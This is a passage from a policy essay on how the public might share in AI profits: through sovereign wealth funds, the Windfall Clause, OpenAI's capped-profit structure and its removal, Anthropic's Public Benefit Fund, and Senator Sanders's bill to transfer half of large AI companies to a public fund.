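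| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic, Asian data centers | Joined the same round; put $1.6 billion into data centers with an Abu Dhabi fund in September 2025 |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Joined the May 2026 round |
| National Investment Corporation, Kazakhstan | Anthropic | Joined the September 2025 round |
| Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, which builds data centers | Plans 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 |
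| Kuwait Investment Authority | Data centers and power, through a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX | Joined in June 2025 |
| Norway's fund | Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, TSMC and others | $181 billion in these four on 30 June 2026 |

Norway's four stakes are worth twelve times what all sovereign funds invested directly in AI in 2025. Norway got them by following an index, without making any special decision about AI.

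Norway was also late to invest in the AI labs, because its fund may not invest in private equity. The September 2025 round valued Anthropic at $183 billion. At its share price in early December 2026, the company was worth more than eight times as much, though later share sales had diluted the stakes of investors in that round. Qatar, Singapore and Kazakhstan shared in that rise directly, while Norway did so only through its holdings in companies such as Alphabet and Amazon. Its 1.17% stake in Alphabet gives it an indirect claim on about 0.16% of Anthropic, worth roughly $2.5 billion, or $435 per resident.

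Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in deliberately buying AI assets. The state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in everything from chips to models. NYU DRI's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* describes MGX as part of a coordinated plan in which other state companies supply the energy.

### What Norway's holdings would pay

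Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) gives the value of the fund's largest technology stakes at the end of June, and McIntyre's *Norway Made $184 Billion In First Half* (2026) gives Norway's population as 5.7 million. The table divides the value of the stakes by the population and takes 3% of the result. It leaves out the fund's $52 billion stake in Apple because Apple's profits come mostly from selling phones.

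| Company | Norway's stake | Value | Per resident | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion | $10,900 | $330 |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | $50 billion | $8,800 | $260 |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion | $6,100 | $180 |
| TSMC | 1.7% | $34 billion | $6,000 | $180 |
| SpaceX | 0.05% | $1.2 billion | $200 | $10 |
| Total | | $182 billion | $32,000 | $960 |

A family of four thus has about $128,000 in these companies through the state, and the rule allows the government to spend about $3,840 a year on the family's behalf. That would help, but it would not replace a lost salary. These shares are less than a tenth of the fund, which is worth about $419,000 per resident. Spending 3% of the whole fund would come to about $12,600 per resident a year.

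The value of the fund's holdings changes quickly. Oninvest's *The world's largest sovereign fund has cut stakes in U.S. bigtechs* reports that its Microsoft shares were worth 458.5 billion kroner at the end of 2025. Six months later they were worth about 330 billion. The whole fund lost 3% of its value between June and September, ending at 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

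Norway also needed thirty years and a lot of oil to build its fund. Few countries can do the same before AI changes their labor markets, if it does.

### Newer funds and the stalled American plan

Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, according to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026). That is about £7 per person, and paying out 3% of it each year would give each person 22 pence annually. The unit's stated purpose is national security, so it would be unfair to judge it as a way of sharing wealth, but it would also be wrong to count it as one.

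Canada launched its first national sovereign wealth fund in April 2026. Ma's *Where Sovereign Capital Meets National AI Ambitions* reports that South Korea's National Growth Fund bought shares in an AI chip company and a model developer in a single quarter. China's main state chip fund has also moved into AI models by taking a stake in DeepSeek at a $50 billion valuation. The Korean and Chinese purchases are strategic investments in domestic companies. They may help a country build its own AI industry, but they are weaker insurance than a broad foreign portfolio, because a domestic company may fail just when foreign rivals are taking its customers and the country's jobs.

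In the US, President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund. The White House reportedly sent their plan back unapproved in May 2026, amid doubts about where the money would come from and whether the president could create such a fund without Congress. The government has bought shares without one. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Separate agencies made the deals, and any income goes back to the government, which has no rule for spending it and no way of directing it to workers who lose their jobs.

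### Investing borrowed money

Norway paid for its fund with surplus oil money, but most governments are in debt. In an essay in the Wilson Center's *For Want of a Nail*, Jerry Haar suggests paying for an American fund from surplus revenue, such as energy income, trade surpluses or specific taxes. But the federal government has not run a budget surplus since 2001, and the US has a trade deficit. Without a new tax or a spending cut, the government would have to borrow all the money it put into the fund.

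A government that borrows $100 billion at 5% to buy shares makes $2 billion after interest in the first year if the shares return 7%. If they fall by 53%, as in NBIM's test, it loses $53 billion and still owes $5 billion in interest.

Governments that pay high interest would lose money on average by borrowing to invest. In a guest essay in IFSWF's review, the economist Bernardo Bortolotti reports that African governments paid about 8.5% on ten-year dollar bonds in 2025. Norway's fund has earned about 6.9% a year since 1998, before adjusting for inflation. A government that borrowed at 8.5% and earned 6.9% would lose about $1.60 a year on every $100 borrowed. Bortolotti advises such governments to pay down their debts first, which gives a guaranteed return equal to the interest they save.

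Defenders of a fund can argue that rich countries borrow at low interest rates and that shares have usually earned more than government bonds over long periods. The extra return compensates investors for risk, and people with savings can already earn it by buying shares themselves. Households without savings can't, because no bank would lend them money at the government's rate to buy shares. A state fund can take that risk on their behalf. Borrowing to invest also differs only in degree from investing a surplus, since a government with a surplus could repay debt instead of buying shares.

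I find this reply convincing for a modest, diversified fund in a country that can borrow cheaply. It does not justify borrowing heavily to buy a few AI companies, since a crash would increase the debt just as tax revenue fell.

### Countries without savings

State funds could narrow the wealth gap within countries but widen it between them. Bortolotti counts 37 of Africa's 54 states without a working sovereign fund, and the continent's funds hold only 1.6% of sovereign fund assets worldwide. If AI replaces call-center and office work in poorer countries while richer states collect the dividends, the funds will mostly insure people who need it less.

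Kazakhstan's stake in Anthropic shows that a fund can invest in a leading lab without coming from one of the richest countries, although Kazakhstan does have oil. Some African countries have minerals used in the AI supply chain. The Democratic Republic of Congo has about half of the world's cobalt reserves, and Bortolotti suggests using funds to turn such minerals into steadier income. That would fit the advice in *Lead, Own, Share* to invest in supply chains, but a cobalt mine earns nothing extra if the profits of AI go to chip designers and labs. A country with neither minerals nor savings gains nothing from this approach unless richer countries share their returns.

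### Rulers and citizens

Another worry is that strategic funds serve governments more than the people who nominally own them. UAO Research cites an IMF working paper which found that Gulf states deliberately use foreign investment to transform their economies, with financial return as one aim among several. Such a fund may overpay for a stake, at its citizens' expense, because its government wants chips or influence. Abu Dhabi has no elected parliament that can ask what the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic cost or who will receive the gains.

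The Gulf governments could answer that their citizens need an economy that outlasts oil, and that access to AI chips may be worth more to them than a slightly higher return. That could well be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the funds paid and what they got in exchange.

Politics also affects savings funds. After a public argument over companies involved in Israel's war in Gaza, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's fund in 2025 while a committee reviewed the rules. But Norwegians could follow that argument because the fund publishes its holdings, and they can vote out the politicians who set its rules. Prospect asks what an AI-fuelled American fund would be for. If a government writes that purpose and a spending rule into law before it buys any shares, its citizens can hold it to both.

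## The case for AI companies pledging part of their gains in advance

A government that buys AI shares has to pay the same price as any other investor, and a country without savings cannot buy them at all. Neither problem arises if the companies give away part of their gains. Few companies would do that once they are rich, so advocates want them to promise to do so in advance. Two frontier labs have tried this. OpenAI limited its investors' profits in 2019 and dropped the limit in 2025, and Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund in the autumn of 2026.

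### The windfall clause

The best-known design is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. It proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. A company earns a windfall when its yearly profit, before income tax, exceeds 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned one.

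The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The table applies the rates to a company that earns $3 trillion, or 2.5% of current world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Rate | Owed on a $3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
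| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion, on the remaining $1.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | Anything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | | $370.8 billion |

This company would give away about 12% of its profit, or around $45 for every person alive. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it lets the company and the recipients practice while the sums are small. It also makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

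When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% bracket. Two companies central to AI have since reached it. Alphabet earned about $159 billion before tax in 2025, some of it from paper gains on stakes in other companies, and Nvidia earned about $141 billion in the year to January 2026. If both had signed the pledge, Alphabet would have owed about $400 million and Nvidia about $200 million.

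The independent labs are far below the threshold. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and OpenAI still loses money, according to press reports. Even a lab with $1 trillion in annual profit would owe only $8.8 billion, or less than 1%. The clause is insurance against an extreme outcome, and it would raise very little if AI companies only became the most profitable businesses in the world.

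### Why a company might sign early

It costs a company little today to promise to give away money it will probably never have. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. World output by then would be about $268 trillion, so the company would owe $488 billion a year under its pledge. They discount future payments by 10% a year, because money due later matters less to a company now, and multiply by the 1% chance. The expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

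The formula multiplies each year's value by 0.9, while the usual method divides it by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion. That is still small for a company with a chance at trillions.

In return, the company might gain goodwill from customers and find it easier to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Anthropic's huge stock awards suggest that AI researchers are expensive even for a company with a public mission. But Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program that matches their donations of shares, so giving seems to matter to many of the people labs want to hire.

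A company might also sign a pledge to protect itself from governments. If AI put millions of people out of work while one company earned trillions, politicians would be tempted to seize its profits, and an existing promise to share them might satisfy voters. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar in 1946. It had made so much from selling uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization, so it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

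Pledges have advantages for the public too. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier, shorter version of the proposal, points out that a pledge requires persuading only individual companies, not political majorities. The money can also be spent in other countries, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) argues, using a model of competing labs, that an early pledge could make the race between them safer.

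But a pledge has a low expected cost only if the company signs early. Suppose a lab today sees a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036. With standard discounting, the expected cost is about $207 billion, or about 9.5% of Anthropic's fully diluted value in early December 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved. It may already be too late for the leading labs to sign at a low expected cost.

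### Whether a court would enforce it

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets companies give to charity, and its judges normally defer to directors' business decisions. But a gift must be reasonable in size, and the courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible giving, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The $370.8 billion in the table would exceed that limit.

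O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed it. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million, and he later made $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when he received them. The argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on such a clause, and the argument is weaker if the company signs when a windfall is already likely.

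A signed clause would probably bind the company. It would be an ordinary contract if the organization distributing the money took on duties in return, such as setting up programs. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing back, although California and New York require that someone has acted because of the promise.

Even if a promise is legally binding, someone must be able and willing to enforce it. A company that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could outspend its opponents in court or even bribe officials. They suggest requiring the company to pay its opponents' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company win the case.

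### Escaping a promise based on profits

A company could try to avoid its pledge by moving its profits elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simplest ways of doing this. The contract can cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving profits between them doesn't change what the company owes. If the company sells its AI business to a buyer that never signed, the sale price counts as profit, and the company owes a share of that instead.

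It is harder to stop a company from spending the money before it becomes profit. Labs have good reasons to spend heavily on computing, and an outsider would struggle to tell a sensible data center from one built to avoid a donation. Zinner notes that Anthropic has spending commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If a lab kept reinvesting at that rate, a rising share price could make its owners much richer while the lab owed nothing under the clause.

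Accounting rules can have the same effect. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. The loss arose because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes. Under a pledge based on reported profit, Anthropic's best half-year so far would have counted as a large loss.

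O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two other designs that would avoid parts of this problem. A company could limit what each investor may earn and give away the rest, as OpenAI was then doing. Or it could promise shares instead of cash and issue them as its market value rises. Anthropic's fund resembles the second design.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

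OpenAI loosened its cap on investors' returns before dropping it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would have reached about 620 times after ten years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

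In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended removing the cap, writing that it had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. The company also argued that investors contributing such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Those investors had some bargaining power because a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned five years earlier that investment might move to companies that had not pledged any of their gains.

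Critics, including former OpenAI employees, replied that the profits above the cap already belonged to the nonprofit, and so to the public it was meant to serve. The early investors had accepted the cap when they invested. In the critics' view, OpenAI gave those investors something valuable they had not paid for, just as it began to look possible that profits would exceed the cap.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion.

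| Total OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The 26% stake is better for the public if OpenAI is an ordinary success, because the Foundation shares in the profits from the first dollar. The cap is much better if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined. The right to extra shares would reduce the cap's advantage in that case, though dilution from new investors would increase it.

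OpenAI is therefore right that the public received something of value in exchange. But its founders designed the cap for the extreme case, and in that case the public gave up most of what it had been promised. A windfall clause will probably face the same pressure to change once a windfall looks likely.

The public had some protection because a charity controlled OpenAI. This meant the attorneys general of California and Delaware could examine the plan, and they let it go ahead only after OpenAI agreed to conditions. An ordinary company that goes back on a voluntary pledge may not need anyone's permission.

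### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its pledge a month before its shares began trading. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, with up to 2% more for every 50% rise in its value. The pledge has one advantage over a windfall clause, because the fund receives non-voting shares at once instead of depending on a future profit that may never come.

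Anthropic will measure the rises from the $83 offer price, a starting point given in the final prospectus but not in the announcement. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026) describes the prospectus in detail. The board may first add shares at $124.50 and again at $186.75. Before it can do so, the closing price must exceed the target on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must exceed it too. Anthropic closed at $121.04 on 3 December, so the board could face its first decision as early as spring 2027.

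The fund holds 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The table shows what the shares would be worth after two 50% rises, assuming Anthropic has about 18 billion shares and the fund gives none away.

| Share price | Fund's value if the board adds nothing | Fund's value if the board adds 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $150 billion |
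| $186.75 | $158 billion | $294 billion |

The board's discretion is thus worth about $136 billion by the second rise. If the shares rose tenfold and the board made every addition in full, the fund would own about 14% of the company. If it made none, dilution would leave the fund with less than 5%. The fund's stake has already fallen from 5% of the fully diluted shares at the end of June to about 4.7% after the listing.

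Other shareholders pay for the pledge. Someone who invested $100 at the offer price and saw it grow to $150 would lose about $3 if the full 2% were added. That seems modest, and it did not deter buyers, who put a record sum into Anthropic's IPO a month after the announcement. OpenAI's investors objected to a limit on their gains, whereas Anthropic's give up a small percentage and keep an unlimited upside. This is good evidence that a small pledge in shares can survive in a competitive market, though it doesn't show whether a large one could.

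### The other 15%

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for only a quarter of that. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, or about 7% of the company's fully diluted shares. The remaining 8% or so must come from employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares.

At the offer price, the founders' pledge is worth about $108 billion, considerably more than the fund, but it is also the least secure part. 日本時事新聞 reports that the prospectus describes the pledge as a statement of intent that each founder may withdraw, with no legal obligation and no fixed date or recipient. The founders may well keep their word. They made the promise when they started the company, before the shares were worth much, as supporters of early pledges recommend.

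Anthropic has already issued tens of millions of shares under the matching program. It recorded $2.1 billion in expenses for the program in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating costs. Google set an encouraging precedent. Before its own IPO in 2004, it promised about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year.

### Who controls the fund

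Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away until the board approves separate rules for the fund. After that, four managers will decide. Three are Anthropic founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to improve health care in poorer countries. Shah has relevant experience but is not a complete outsider, because he also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

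*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a reply to the Oxford proposal, argues that pledges like this mainly benefit a company's managers. Shareholders would otherwise have received the money and spent it in thousands of different ways, but under a pledge a few executives may choose the causes and get the credit. A chief executive who signs early is also praised immediately, while later shareholders pay. The objection applies fairly well to Anthropic's fund, at least until the fund has more independent managers, but less well to a scheme that divides the money equally among a large group of people.

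Anthropic has not named any recipients or given a payment schedule for the fund. It mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and promises more detail in the coming months on how the fund will operate.

Some vagueness about recipients is reasonable, because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt most, and a list drawn up in 2026 could look badly chosen by 2036. But Anthropic could still settle how it will choose them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest written reasons for major decisions, outside reviews and even elections for some of the people in charge.

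Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company that it owns outright, instead of a charity. It says this allows more kinds of giving, and direct payments to workers might be awkward for a charity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations. It also reports that Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thinks payments outside ordinary charity would make the public benefit harder to judge. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $3.5 billion for a $70 billion fund. Anthropic's fund has no such minimum.

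Anthropic's stockholders appear to have approved the fund. The company made its October pledge subject to their vote, and the November prospectus describes the transfer of shares as complete, although 日本時事新聞 reports no date or result for a vote. People who bought shares in the IPO had no part in the decision, but they could read about the fund before they bought.

It is less clear who could object if Anthropic changed the plan. The shares stay inside the company until the fund gives them to someone else, and a worker who hopes for a payment has no specific promise to sue over. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its mission as well as its investors' interests. If a company of this kind is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue over that duty. But shareholders would usually gain if the fund gave away less, so few have a reason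 to sue on the public's behalf.

Anthropic could fix much of this by transferring the shares permanently to an independent charity or trust. It would lose some of the flexibility it wanted, and it could no longer take the shares back if it ran short of money or its board changed its mind. The public would then own a stake that Anthropic could not cancel, and a trustee or an attorney general could defend it in court.

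## The case for giving the public a stake, from 5% to 50%

Anthropic owns its public benefit fund, but other proposals would give the public shares in AI companies directly. OpenAI reportedly offered the US government 5% of its stock in July 2026, two weeks after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take 50% of every large AI company. Sanders and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agree that ordinary people should own part of AI before most of its profits are made, but they disagree about how much and whether the companies should have a choice.

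### From a 2021 essay to an offer of 5%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed public ownership in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* described an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into it in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens, and Altman thought each person's portion could be worth about $13,500 a year within a decade. If nobody sold the shares, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years. The tax would have been compulsory for large companies in every industry, and would have transferred much more than OpenAI has since offered to give.

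OpenAI returned to the idea on 6 April 2026 in a set of policy proposals, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). One proposal was a Public Wealth Fund for all citizens, including those with no investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's description of a fund with a wide range of assets in companies that build or use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens.

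That breadth would protect the public if the labs earned little and their customers earned a lot. But OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats them as advertising by a company under pressure from its coming IPO.

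On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its figure on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, and it suggested that other labs give similar stakes. Reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta, though none had agreed. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. It mentions "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, as one way to give households the shares.

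President Trump had already signaled support for the idea. In early June he said that the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that this "could be a beautiful thing". Later that month he argued that it would make Americans rich, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance also signaled support. But the White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

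Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. But Anthropic had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as well as accounts that would give people capital in advance, with priority for those whose jobs are exposed to AI.

A 5% gift costs the government nothing, takes only one dollar in twenty from shareholders, and benefits the public if the company grows. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November accepted a pledge of about the same size. Because the company consents, the gift doesn't need a vote in Congress.

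But private investors would share the cost with a charity. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, every existing holder would lose 5% of the value of their stake, including the OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% of the company in October 2025. At that share, about $11 billion of the $42.6 billion would come from the Foundation, which already has a public mission. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the government's shares carry votes, and how they fit with the Foundation's control of the company.

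Others think 5% is far too little. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has argued that the offer will look modest beside Sanders's bill and that the government will end up nationalizing frontier labs anyway. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that either the promised riches are hype or 5% of them is not nearly enough to cover the damage.

### How Sanders's bill would transfer half the shares

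The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, numbered S. 4825, is the bill that Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from these activities:

- running AI data centers
- making chips, computers, networking equipment or storage for AI
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, about the scale of the largest models of 2023
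- researching or making advanced robots

So Nvidia, data center owners and robot makers would have to hand over shares along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half the company. Kestrel, the invented company with ten shares, would have to issue ten more and receive nothing for them. Its founder's stake would fall from 60% to 30%, and the outside investor's from 40% to 20%. If Kestrel was worth $1,000, its two owners would have $500 between them and the public would have the other $500. The new shares would have to match the company's existing mix of share classes, so the Treasury would get half the votes as well as half the profits.

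The tax is only loosely one-time, because whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund to keep the public's stake at half. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to bring the public's stake to 60%.

Companies with other businesses would first have 90 days to split off their AI work. Alphabet would have to part with DeepMind, and SpaceX with xAI. The new AI companies could not own part of a business outside AI or share directors with one, and no company with other businesses could own shares in them. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their 28% of Anthropic. The timetable looks unrealistic, since the telephone company AT&T agreed to its own breakup in January 1982 and needed almost two years to carry it out.

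### Who would vote for the public

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House supply. One commissioner would represent labor, and four others would cover fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to the same party. None could own AI shares, and none could work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

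These rules would keep out some obvious conflicts of interest, but they would give the majority party a lot of influence. Congressional leaders would have to consult the minority about five of the seats, but a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. The president could fire a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but that protection might not last. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a president could ask it to extend that ruling to commissions.

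The commission would use its votes to elect as many directors as possible to each company's board. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use them to coordinate how rival companies compete.

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants these powers as much as the money. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The commission's goals include keeping the companies solvent but not maximizing returns, so it could approve a decision that reduces the public's dividend. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI may value slowing it down more than receiving a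 dividend.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, and it would usually win elections because many small shareholders never vote. But private owners could block the commission if they all voted together. Abdul for Senate's 2026 platform, *First, Do No Harm*, would avoid this deadlock by having the public appoint or elect one director more than half.

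Opponents dislike the powers because they would give the government a say in how the companies are run, which is also why Sanders wants them. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that the commission amounts to a new regulator on top of a seizure of property. Critics also worry about the state both owning and regulating the same companies.

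### What each resident would get

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that a year would provide $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million US residents, which matches the office's claim of "more than $1,000".

A 5% stake in the companies that Trump named would pay much less. The table values Anthropic by its share price on 3 December 2026, and OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which it was reportedly seeking investment in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). For xAI, it uses the listing value of all of SpaceX, which overstates the value of the AI part.

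| Company | Value | A 5% stake | Stake per resident | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion | $88.5 billion | $259 | $13 |
| Anthropic | $1.58 trillion | $79 billion | $231 | $12 |
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $10 |
| Total | $4.75 trillion | $237.5 billion | $694 | $35 |

A family of four would receive about $140 a year, or $35 per person. Even if all three companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would be only about $350 per person.

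Raising the public's stake in these three companies from 5% to 50% would give each resident about $350 a year. About two thirds of the $1,000 Sanders promised would therefore have to come from other companies, mainly chipmakers and the AI businesses of the large technology firms. Nvidia alone was worth about $4.8 trillion at the end of June, and a 50% stake in it would make up about a third of the fund.

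The bill does not guarantee the check. It authorizes Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund each year, after administrative costs, but Congress would have to pass a law to do so and could choose to spend all of the money on health care, education or housing. The size of such payments can also vary. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and Schena puts the 2026 payment at $1,200.

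The fund would also need cash, and shares provide cash only when companies pay dividends or the fund sells them. A fund that owned half of each company would get half of each dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to collect $350 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia together earned about $300 billion before tax in their latest financial years. Under the bill, no payout can require the commission to sell shares, but the commission may choose to. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade. The remaining stake could still be worth more than the original 50% if share prices rose fast enough.

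Sanders's office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in value. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half of the companies and so would take half of any fall. In the 53% share crash that Norway's fund has modeled, the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $480.

### Did everyone help to build AI?

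Sanders justifies the transfer by arguing that the public already helped to make AI. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific papers and online conversations, mostly without paying the people who produced them. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Sanders counts every tweet, email and article that Americans write as part of this material. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Altman as saying that AI models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings". Taxpayers also funded much of the research behind neural networks and the early internet.

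This argument is stronger for the public as a group than for any one person. A lab could delete everything one retired teacher had posted online without making its model worse, but it would have no model if it deleted what everyone had written. So no individual can bargain for a payment. A public fund avoids this difficulty because it pays people without measuring what each of them contributed.

A skeptic can reply that any company could have read most of the same websites and scientific papers, and that most companies made nothing valuable from them. The successful labs stood out because of the talent and computing power they paid for. We don't usually think that a doctor owes half her income to the people who wrote her textbooks, or that a novelist owes royalties to everyone who shaped the English language.

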